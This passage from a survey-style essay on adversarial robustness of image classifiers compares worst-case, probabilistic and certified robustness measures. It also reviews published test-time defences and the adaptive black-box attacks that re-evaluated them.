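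### Eight documented cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations have no immediate need for a robust model. They begin with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of a normal classifier, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. They assume that every attack on the normal classifier succeeds and that attacks on the robust one achieve nothing. If all mistakes cost the same, the two classifiers break even when

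(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which simplifies to z = A · p.

If an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust classifier has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Robust training also takes extra computation, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. A company choosing between two already trained classifiers may not need to do that computation.

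Real robust classifiers do fail under attack, but they can still pass this test. Based on the accuracy figures given earlier, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench makes fewer mistakes than the normally trained one once about 1.5% of inputs come from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack. If a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

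The dispute is therefore about the value of p. Raff and colleagues rate black-box evasion as "Realistic" for a typical company and white-box evasion as "Impractical", which puts p close to zero. They say these ratings rest partly on their own judgement. Their main argument is that an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead, and malware authors can hide their code with ready-made packing tools.

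They then examine eight published cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They give six reasons why a reported attack may pose little practical risk:

- The attacker had an easier way to achieve the same thing.
- The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
- The defender could largely prevent it with ordinary measures outside machine learning.
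- Researchers carried it out only on prepared data, without the rest of the system.
- Researchers carried it out in realistic conditions, but it isn't clear who would do so with malice.
- Someone reported the weakness to the company, which then acted on it.

| Case | What happened | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Outsiders extracted a list of trusted text from the product and added some of it to malware, which then passed as harmless | Reported to the company |
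| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy from data that the product left in e-mails, then used it for a transfer attack | Goal not achieved, because other parts of the filter still worked; reported to the company |
| Facial recognition service | A badly configured web service exposed the training data and code | Reported to the company |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed face checks with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | Ordinary measures available |
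| Face recognition "hat" | A printed patch on a hat stopped a system from recognising the wearer | Prepared data; goal not achieved; easier way available |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong person | Prepared data; goal not achieved; ordinary measures available |
| Machine translation | Researchers copied a translation model by querying it | Prepared data; no clear malicious user; goal not achieved |
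| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | None |

Eight cases are too few to show how common any kind of attack is, and they include only attacks that somebody made public. The last two don't involve fooling a classifier. Among those that do, the tax office fraud is the only crime with a known loss, and Raff and colleagues class it as black-box.

The antivirus and spam filter cases are the most useful for choosing between A and B, because both involve commercial products. In each, outsiders learned what they needed from the product itself, without an insider's help or a break-in. They reported what they found, but the next person to look might not. Raff and colleagues call robust methods one of the only viable options for the antivirus product, since anyone could obtain a copy and take it apart.

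They say robust models help most when thieves have already stolen a company's data, or when the company ships its model to users who can reverse-engineer it. Their other exceptions are governments, which face hostile states with enormous resources; banks, where a successful attack pays well; and companies whose models other firms build into their own products.

They don't expect p to stay near zero even for everyone else. They write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so robustness belongs in its long-term plans. Evtimov and colleagues describe the same process as a game of whack-a-mole, where adversaries switch to new inputs whenever a defender trains the model to handle the old ones. Language-model agents that can build attacks may speed this up. The next easiest way in won't always be through the weights,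 though, and could just as well be a stolen password or a long series of queries.

### Which deployments put the weights within reach?

The replies show that white-box attackers can't be dismissed in general, but they don't show that such attackers are equally likely everywhere. A company's knowledge of its own deployment is more useful for judging that likelihood than the number of recorded attacks.

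| Deployment | What an outside attacker can plausibly get | Is white-box access plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The exact classifier, with unlimited private testing | Yes, from the first day |
| Classifier on users' phones or computers | A copy to take apart and test offline | Yes, with some reverse engineering |
| Classifier supplied to other companies | A copy from any customer that holds one | Yes, if one customer leaks it |
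| Private classifier at a bank or government body | The weights, through an insider or a break-in | Yes, for a well-funded attacker |
| Fine-tuned public model behind an online service | A close surrogate, plus answers to queries | Not exactly, but transfer attacks may come close |
| Online service with scores and unlimited queries | Enough answers for a score-based attack or a trained surrogate | No, unless the weights leak |
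| Label-only service with monitored accounts and few queries | A few labels and whatever surrogate the attacker can build | No, unless the weights leak |
| Internal system with no outside inputs or outputs | Almost nothing | No, except for insiders |

In the first four rows, a company should expect attacks like those in the white-box column if someone would gain from them, so B is the safer choice. For the label-only service, A's advantage under transfer attack could matter more than B's advantage under white-box attack, but only if A's advantage holds against surrogates other than the one in the example.

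A deployment can also move to a different row after the company has chosen its classifier. A service that starts online may later run on customers' phones, and a badly configured server can expose a private model. Retraining every few months, which Raff and colleagues suggest to make old attacks stop working, would limit the damage from a leak. But if the company starts each round of training from the leaked weights, the thief still has a good surrogate.

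## Does a worst-case score measure the failures that matter?

An attacker who has the classifier's weights may still make changes outside the perturbation budget, which the white-box column doesn't measure. Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many of the changes within the budget fool the classifier. Either omission can result in a ranking of two classifiers that has little to do with how often they will fail in use.

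### Attackers who don't need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers must keep their changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed a similar limit, where the attacker receives a random input and may only make changes with a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues instead sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

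| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and guards |
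| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Image spam, working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The pirate has to get past a program that compares the stream with the original broadcast. The viewers want to see the fight and don't mind if the pirate crops the picture, adds a wide border or films a television screen. A classifier could have perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 and still miss all of these streams.

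Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but wherever a white pixel replaces a black one, the colour values change by 255 steps, about 32 times that budget.

Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about the altered stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss it can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every classifier. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They therefore doubt that a sign classifier should sacrifice accuracy on ordinary signs to resist tiny changes.

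The usual rules also give the attacker a starting image, whereas a spammer can choose one. Robust accuracy takes the worst change to each image but averages over images. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, so if an attacker tries five random images, there is about a 78% chance that at least one is vulnerable.

A low small-norm score is a bad sign for defending against these attackers too. A pirate who can crop a picture can also make invisible changes to it, so every failure within the small budget is also a failure under the looser rules. But a high score doesn't show how well the classifier would do against the pirate, so a company that expects cropping should test with cropped pictures.

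### A millionth and a tenth

Suppose the budget is right, and classifiers C and D both label an unaltered image correctly. C fails on a millionth of the changes allowed to that image, and D fails on a tenth. Robust accuracy gives both classifiers zero for the image.

Two other measures tell them apart. Both need a rule for drawing changes at random, usually with equal probability across the whole budget. Let v(x) be the probability that a random change makes the classifier mislabel input x. Over N test inputs, the two measures are:

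- Average-case: (1/N) · Σᵢ (1 − v(xᵢ)).
- Quantile: (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ v(xᵢ) ≤ ρ ], the share of inputs on which random changes succeed with probability at most ρ.

For this image, C scores 0.999999 on the average-case measure and D scores 0.9. With a tolerance ρ of 0.01, C passes the quantile measure and D fails. With ρ at 0.1, both pass. Researchers call both measures "probabilistic robustness".

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between the extremes. It uses the classifier's loss ℓ, a number that is large when the classifier is confidently wrong:

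L_q(x) = ( E[ ℓ(x + δ)^q ] )^(1/q)

Here E is the average over random changes δ. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average loss. Raising the losses to a higher power gives the largest ones more weight, and as q goes to infinity only the maximum counts. If the loss is 10 wherever the classifier fails and 0.1 elsewhere, C scores 0.1 at q = 1 and D scores 1.1. At q = 10 the scores are 2.5 and 7.9, and at q = 100 they are 8.7 and 9.8, so the difference in how often C and D fail matters less as q grows.

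The average is hard to estimate when q is large, because random draws rarely hit the changes that dominate it. Rice and colleagues used a sampler that starts with random changes, then uses gradients to find and increasingly favour those with higher loss. They measured the loss of three CIFAR-10 networks, where lower is better, at a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255).

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Gradient attack |
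|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

In this table, the adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1 and the best from q = 100 onwards, so the choice of q determines which ranks first. Rice and colleagues think people probably want robustness somewhere in the middle. They may be right, but they don't say which q suits which deployment.

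### Training for most changes instead of all

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, preferred the quantile measure because ρ is easy to interpret. They argued that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events, and trained a network to resist most changes rather than all of them. For each training image, their method draws random changes and minimises the average loss over roughly the fraction ρ with the highest loss. Investors use the same kind of average to measure the risk of large losses.

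On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the probabilistic network had 93.82% clean accuracy and passed the quantile test at ρ = 0.01 on 88.55% of images, compared with 84.38% and 82.32% for an adversarially trained network. Under a gradient attack, the probabilistic network's accuracy fell to 0.71%, while the adversarially trained network kept 47.07%. An ordinarily trained network scored 1.25% under the same attack, so the probabilistic method had added no protection against an attacker who searches for perturbations that cause errors.

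*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the quantile results. It found that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness, even on probabilistic robustness, and suggested that there may be little practical need for those methods.

Much of the disagreement is over which images to count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues score only the images that a network labels correctly before any change, and criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including the rest. They argue that a network isn't usefully robust if it keeps giving the same wrong label under noise. That is true, but the quantile measure as Robey and colleagues define it already counts such an image as a failure, because the network must label the altered copies correctly. Excluding the image hides an error that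 the deployer will still face.

The table gives the benchmark's average-case figures for one type of CIFAR-10 network under random changes of up to 0.03. The last column multiplies each figure by clean accuracy to approximate the share of all images labeled correctly after these changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Random changes, initially correct images | Random changes, all images |
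|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training beats noise training by half a point on the images that each network already gets right, but loses by about ten points on all images. The noise-trained network is therefore the better choice for small accidental changes, although its lead disappears when the random changes are four times as large. The hybrid method trains on fooling changes surrounded by the largest region of other fooling changes. It recovers some clean accuracy and loses a little accuracy under AutoAttack, but takes about five times as long to train as the adversarial method in the table.

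Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, show the same conflict when comparing two networks that both had some adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their method raised the average-case score at the highest noise level from 77.03% to 80.62%, again counting only initially correct images. Accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The new network is therefore the better choice for someone who expects accidents rather than attackers.

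They attribute the fall to a weighting that gives the most extreme altered images less influence during training. But the network scored 32.15% under attack without the weighting too, so most of the fall seems to come from the different way the method generates its training images.

### Chance and malice

One objection to these averages is that an attacker doesn't draw changes at random. C fails on only a millionth of the allowed changes, but a white-box attack uses the gradient to search for them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an attacker needs only one working example, while the defender ideally has to stop them all.

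Rarity gives little protection, as a simple classifier illustrates. Suppose it adds up all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image with equal weight and compares the total with a threshold. When every value moves randomly by up to 8 steps, most movements cancel out. If someone moves every value by 8 steps in the same direction, the total shifts about 90 times as far as it typically does at random.

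If random changes fool this classifier one time in a million, as they do C, an attacker can fool it by moving about 42% of the values by one step each. If random changes fool it one time in ten, as they do D, moving 11% of the values by one step is enough. Both changes are far smaller than the budget allows. Random changes fool C 100,000 times less often than D, but anyone with the weights could immediately find a failure in either.

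Neural networks are more complicated, but Robey and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. For two classes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions, they prove that the accuracy lost by resisting nearly all changes shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the accuracy lost by resisting every change does not. They present this as an advantage of the probabilistic approach, and it is one when the changes are accidental. But it also means that in high dimensions a classifier can pass almost any random test and still be easy to attack.

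Frequency does matter when an attacker can only guess at random. If C and D each face 100 random guesses, C fails with a probability of 0.01% and D with a probability of over 99.99%. The same calculation can help choose ρ. To keep the success rate of 100 random guesses below 1%, v(x) has to be at most about 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01, the strictest in Robey and colleagues' results, would let such an attacker succeed up to 63% of the time. The argument doesn't extend to attackers who use the classifier's answers to improve their next guess, as score-based and decision-based attacks do.

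Gilmer and colleagues add that the right measure depends on who moves first. If attackers have to settle on a method before the company trains its classifier, that method produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The company can collect some of these inputs, train on them and measure how often the classifier fails. The average over those inputs is then the right measure, unless attackers can study the new classifier and change their method.

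A company should use an average or a quantile to measure robustness to camera noise, compression and other accidental changes. It should preferably test the kinds of change its system encounters, since uniform noise is only a substitute for them. For attackers who can search for failures, it should use the worst case within a realistic set of changes. Most systems face both accidents and attackers, so it is important to know how much protecting against the worst case reduces performance on ordinary inputs.

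### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the classic argument that a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. They constructed a data set in which one strong feature matches the correct label with probability p, and many weak features each match it only slightly. Combining the weak features gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but a small change to each of them reverses the label they indicate. They proved that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ can have robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p at 95%, a classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy. The proof applies to their artificial data and doesn't establish how large the trade-off has to be for photographs.

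Bunzel measured the shortfall in clean accuracy for 186 robust networks listed by RobustBench. The shortfall depends heavily on what the networks are compared with. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

| Data set and budget | Against the best ordinary network | Against an ordinary network of similar design | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
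| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The middle column comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it is approximate. For 94 of the networks, nobody had published a figure for the same design, so Bunzel used a related one. The first column is closer to the choice a company faces if it can deploy any network.

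The leading robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network on RobustBench. But the robust network is larger and had far more training data, so this gap probably understates how much clean accuracy robust training sacrifices. The gap grows to 5.8 points when the comparison is with the best ordinary network in Bunzel's data, which has 99.50% clean accuracy.

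Compared with that network, the robust one breaks even when about 7.3% of inputs are attacked, up from about 1.5%, assuming that AutoAttack would defeat the ordinary network completely. A deployer who compares against the weaker baseline could therefore choose a robust network when an ordinary one would serve better.

A company can also recover some clean accuracy by using a classifier that mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. RobustBench lists one with 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its accuracy is 1.6 points higher than the leading network's on unaltered images and 5.7 points lower under attack.

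### Can a proof settle it?

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the label, so it doesn't depend on whether an attack has found a rare change that does. Some methods calculate the range of values that each layer of the network could produce when the input varies within the budget. If the final ranges leave only one possible label, the input is certified. These calculations suit small networks.

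Randomised smoothing works with much larger ones. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability at least p₁ and the runner-up has at most p₂, then no change with an L2 length below

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.25, p₁ at 90% and p₂ at 10%, r is 0.32. The method turns the network's average behaviour under noise into a worst-case guarantee, though only for the majority vote and only with high statistical confidence, because it estimates the probabilities from samples.

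Getting a certificate can mean giving up accuracy. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. These bounds on its worst-case accuracy are only 0.4 percentage points apart, but its clean accuracy is just 44.73%. The leading network's robust accuracy of 73.71% is far less certain, but most deployers would still prefer that network.

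Cullen and colleagues argue that certified guarantees may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Their main technical objection is that a certificate shows how far an input is from the nearest change of label, but not whether its current label is correct. An attacker can submit an already altered image, and the classifier may certify its wrong answer. A classifier that gives every input the same label with 75% confidence would certify every input.

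This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a certificate on a live input as a sign that the input is safe. It matters much less when choosing between classifiers, because the evaluator knows the correct labels of the test images. Certified accuracy counts a certificate only when the predicted label is correct, so the classifier that gives every input the same label would score badly.

Their point about norms does affect the choice, since an L2 guarantee of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is far too small to cover the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Certificates may not cover rotations or shifts at all, so Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies here too. A proof removes doubt about whether the attack was strong enough, but the company still has to decide whether the proof covers changes its attackers would make.

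Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out changes that won't fool the classifier, which narrows their search, so only trusted users should see them. They accept that any certified improvement helps, even if protection is incomplete, but expect the word "guarantee" to make deployers complacent about other defences. They support this prediction mainly by an analogy with privacy guarantees that came to be used as advertising. A company that knows what its certificate covers can still use it to compare two classifiers.

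## Can black-box robustness break a tie between classifiers?

Two classifiers can be level on worst-case robustness and still differ in use. Ties are common at the bottom of the scale, because ordinarily trained networks nearly all score about zero against a strong white-box attack. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, propose a way to choose between such classifiers. They accept that adaptive attacks are the right way to assess the worst case, but write that this assessment "may be uninteresting for real deployments". When it ends in a draw, they would let black-box robustness decide. Set out in full, the argument runs:

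1. Two classifiers have the same worst-case robustness.
2. Some of the attackers they will meet can only send queries or use surrogates.
3. One of the two classifiers makes fewer mistakes when such people attack it.
4. The two are equal in everything else that matters, such as clean accuracy and running cost.
5. So the deployer should choose the classifier that makes fewer mistakes under black-box attack.

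The conclusion needs the condition about clean accuracy and cost, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. With that condition, the argument is hard to fault, and both sides of the wider dispute can accept it without changing their positions. The minimax rule doesn't choose between tied classifiers, so someone who follows it can accept any tie-break. The argument assumes that some attackers are not white-box, but not that white-box attackers are rare. The hard part is showing that two real classifiers satisfy the premises.

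### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra and colleagues' own example compares a classifier f with a second classifier g, which is f with an "anti-adversary layer" in front of it. An attack shifts an image so as to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The layer shifts it the other way:

1. f labels the image x. Call this label ŷ.
2. The layer uses the gradient to find which way to move each colour value to make f more confident in ŷ.
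3. It moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction, and repeats this K times.
4. f classifies the shifted image, and g returns the result.

In symbols, with L as the loss and γ as the shift:

γ₀ = 0,  γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − α · sign( ∇L( f(x + γₖ), ŷ ) ),  g(x) = f(x + γ_K)

Most of the tests used two steps of 0.15, which together can move a colour value by up to 76 on the 0–255 scale. That is over nine times as far as an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could move it. The layer needs no training and hardly changes clean accuracy.

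Nearly every query returns a high-confidence score, so an attacker who relies on scores has trouble seeing which changes help. Alfarra and colleagues analyse this for SimBA, a simple score-based attack that tries one direction at a time and keeps the changes that work. SimBA needs up to twice as many queries if the layer undoes half of each step, and it never succeeds if the layer undoes the whole step. The proof assumes that the layer moves the input along exactly the direction the attacker has just tried, which a layer that follows the gradient generally won't do.

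The measured gains on CIFAR-10 were large. NES and Bandits are score-based attacks that estimate the gradient. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Training of f | Attack | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | NES, 10,000 queries | 4.8% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary | Bandits, 10,000 queries | 17.2% | 86.4% |
| AWP | NES | 80.1% | 86.9% |
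| AWP | Square Attack | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| AWP | AutoAttack | 60.53% | 79.21% |

Alfarra and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the layer can ignore it and attack f directly, since the altered images that fool f also fool g. They describe f's robust accuracy as a lower bound on g's, but by the same reasoning it is also an upper bound. Neither classifier's robust accuracy can therefore exceed 60.53%, and AutoAttack, which showed g winning under white-box attack, overestimated g by at least 18.7 points. So f and g tie in the worst case, and the results under score-based attack would break the tie in g's favor.

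### Same labels, same robustness

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested g in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found that g's advantage depended on the attacker reading scores. Making a classifier more confident in its answer doesn't change the answer. If someone has altered a photograph of a cat so that f labels it "dog", the layer raises f's confidence in that label.

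They attacked both classifiers with RayS, a decision-based attack, allowing 10,000 queries, and accuracy fell to 66.6% for each. When they tested both on altered images made using f, accuracy was 63.7% for each. They also found that g took about eight times as long to run as f, a slowdown that Alfarra and colleagues had called marginal.

Alfarra and colleagues ran their own label-only test on 100 images. Under one attack, both classifiers kept 86% accuracy. Under another, g kept 86% and f kept 85%, a difference of one image. Clean accuracy was 88%, so neither attack lowered accuracy much. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attacks were set up wrongly or stopped too early.

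The scores are equal because any two classifiers f and g that return the same label for every input have equal accuracy under every label-only attack, at every query limit. Suppose someone runs the same attack on each, with the same random choices. The attack sends both the same first query and gets the same label back. It uses that label to choose the next query, so that query is also the same, and so on to the end. Both runs finish with the same image, which fools either both classifiers or neither.

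Transfer attacks can't separate two classifiers that give every input the same label either. An attacker with a fixed surrogate sends both classifiers the same images, and one who trains a surrogate on the target's labels gets the same surrogate from either one. Robust accuracy depends only on labels, so their worst-case robust accuracy is also equal. Only an attack that uses scores or gradients can do better against one than the other.

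The anti-adversary layer nearly meets this condition. Croce and colleagues observed rare label changes, which they attributed to numerical error and which disappeared when the layer took smaller steps. In one of Alfarra and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, the layer lowered clean accuracy from 59.37% to 58.42%, so it must have changed at least about one label in a hundred. Changes on that scale can't explain a gain of 14 or 68 points.

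### Eight defences that can change labels

The anti-adversary layer is one of nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, all of which do extra computation on each input while classifying it. The other eight can change the label, so the argument about identical labels doesn't settle whether they help, and testing them requires attacking them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for the defence that corrects signals between layers, which has a budget of 2/255.

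| What the defence does | Running time | Earlier figure | Re-measured | Base network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes signals through a neural ODE | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects signals between layers | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss for all labels together | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Shifts the image until two edited copies get similar outputs | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
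| Shifts the image towards what a jointly trained detector considers unaltered | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Does the same with a detector added afterwards | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores natural image structure by comparison with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Most of the earlier figures come from the defences' inventors. Croce and colleagues obtained the 34.5% by reproducing a defence whose inventors had reported about 50%.

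Four of the eight made an already robust network slightly worse. The other four improved networks that had little or no robustness by 4 to 34 points, but the results were still far less robust than ordinary adversarial training. A deployer who had used the earlier figures to break a tie would usually have chosen a slower classifier with no more protection.

Several of the inventors had relied on transfer attacks, and Croce and colleagues found a mistake in how they ran them. When AutoAttack fails to fool the surrogate, it returns the original image by default. An evaluator with a robust surrogate therefore sends the target mostly unaltered images. For the neural ODE defence, transferring AutoAttack's default output gave 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead sent, for each image, the altered version that came closest to fooling the surrogate, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. Anyone who breaks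 a tie with transfer attacks could make the same mistake, and it would favour whichever candidate they tested with the more robust surrogate.

### What protection from score-reading attackers is worth

The anti-adversary layer does hinder attackers who rely on scores, which could be valuable because score-based attacks are quick. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to 39.38% with 100 Square Attack queries at 8/255. They estimate that label-only attacks need thousands of queries to succeed at a useful rate. If a service allows each user only a few hundred queries, removing useful scores could stop many attackers.

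The simplest way to withhold scores from an attacker is to return only labels. An attacker who receives altered scores with an unaltered label can always ignore the scores and run a label-only attack. Withholding scores therefore protects a classifier at least as well as any method that alters the scores and keeps the label. It also takes no extra computation and leaves the attacker no altered scores to decode.

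Chen and colleagues reply that many services have to return confidence scores because users need to know when a classifier is likely to be wrong. This is a good objection to withholding scores, but it does little to support the anti-adversary layer, because users can't tell a safe answer from a doubtful one if the classifier's confidence is high almost everywhere.

Their own defence, AAA, is meant to serve users while misleading attackers. It works on the margin, the gap between the two highest scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A score-based attacker tries to shrink the margin to zero, where the label changes. AAA divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the direction within each, without changing the label. In the lowest interval, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who finds a change that lowers the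 true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. A further adjustment brings the reported confidence closer to the real accuracy, and reduced the average error in confidence from 3.52% to 2.46%.

With AAA, the ordinary network kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, and an adversarially trained network kept 67.44%. The adversarially trained network is far ahead in the worst case, so this isn't a tie-break. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness or protect against transfer and label-only attacks. They add that it would raise a classifier's AutoAttack score "in an undesirable manner".

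Score-based attackers can adapt too. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31% when the attacker searched for larger reported margins. They designed a version of the defense that follows a sine wave, so that the reported margin sometimes moves in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one. This version kept 76.41% accuracy against the same attack.

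Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) have since defeated that version too, in *Dashed Line Defense*. They let the attacker reverse direction whenever progress stops, and also tried attacks that sometimes accept a change that seems to make things worse. The table shows one network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs that it labels correctly without an attack or a defence. Square Attack had 2,500 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

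| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Most successful version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random noise added to the input | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| AAA, straight-line version | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, sine version | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The straight-line version of AAA ranks first of the four defences under the standard attack but last once the attacker adapts. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in white-box evaluations, so evaluations that use only black-box attacks still need adaptive ones.

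*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) also reports that attacking the sine version by reversing direction raised success rates by more than 35%. The paper's defence multiplies all of the network's raw scores by a random number for each query. In principle, an attacker who sees at least three scores can cancel that number with a ratio of score differences, such as the one in AutoAttack, unless rounding has erased the smaller scores.

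Dashed Line Defense makes the reported margin jump between two lines that slope in opposite directions, so an attacker can't rely on either larger or smaller values as a guide. It did best in the table, but its inventors chose the attacks. Like random scaling, it doesn't change the predicted label, which is all that label-only attacks rely on. Fu and colleagues write that their method "neither helps nor harms" against these attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues describe theirs as ineffective against them.

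The newest of these methods, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), alters scores to point the attacker away from the useful direction. On CIFAR-10, it cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.38% to 30.71%, compared with 43.41% for the sine version of AAA. Running time rises by about 15%, and users get less accurate scores. On ImageNet, the total change in the reported probabilities averaged 0.58, about twice as much as with AAA.

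The adaptive test of this method is less convincing. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded 30.12% of the time, while plain Square Attack with the L-infinity budget succeeded 33.83% of the time. Unless the adaptive test used the L2 budget, adapting made the attack weaker. Croce and colleagues advise evaluators to make sure that adaptive attacks beat ordinary ones, because otherwise evaluators learn little about how the defence performs against an attacker who knows it.

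### Adding noise

Randomised defences can behave differently under label-only attack, because the same image may get different labels on different queries. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) add a little noise to each input, which can hide the small score differences that a score-based attacker looks for. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add noise inside the network instead. They argue that this also hinders decision-based attacks, which makes it a better candidate for a tie-break than a method that only alters scores.

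An attacker could try to counter random noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) argues that averaging has a limited effect if the noise is large compared with the attacker's test steps, though larger noise can also lower clean accuracy. Fu and colleagues' results don't show whether averaging works, because none of their adaptive attacks averages repeated queries.

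In later tests, how well noise protected a classifier depended heavily on the attack. In Alfarra and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with input noise kept 84.3% accuracy against Bandits after 10,000 queries but only 25.5% against NES. Javeri and colleagues found that input noise lowered clean accuracy by one point and that Square Attack still succeeded against 80.52% of images.

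Alfarra and colleagues also added noise to the AWP network. Its clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 70.0%, and its accuracy under Square Attack fell from 66.2% to 59.1%. These drops are surprisingly large, because the noise in their other tests was typically under 3 of the 255 colour steps, which should hardly affect a network trained to resist changes of 8 steps. They may have used more noise here, or something may have gone wrong in the test.

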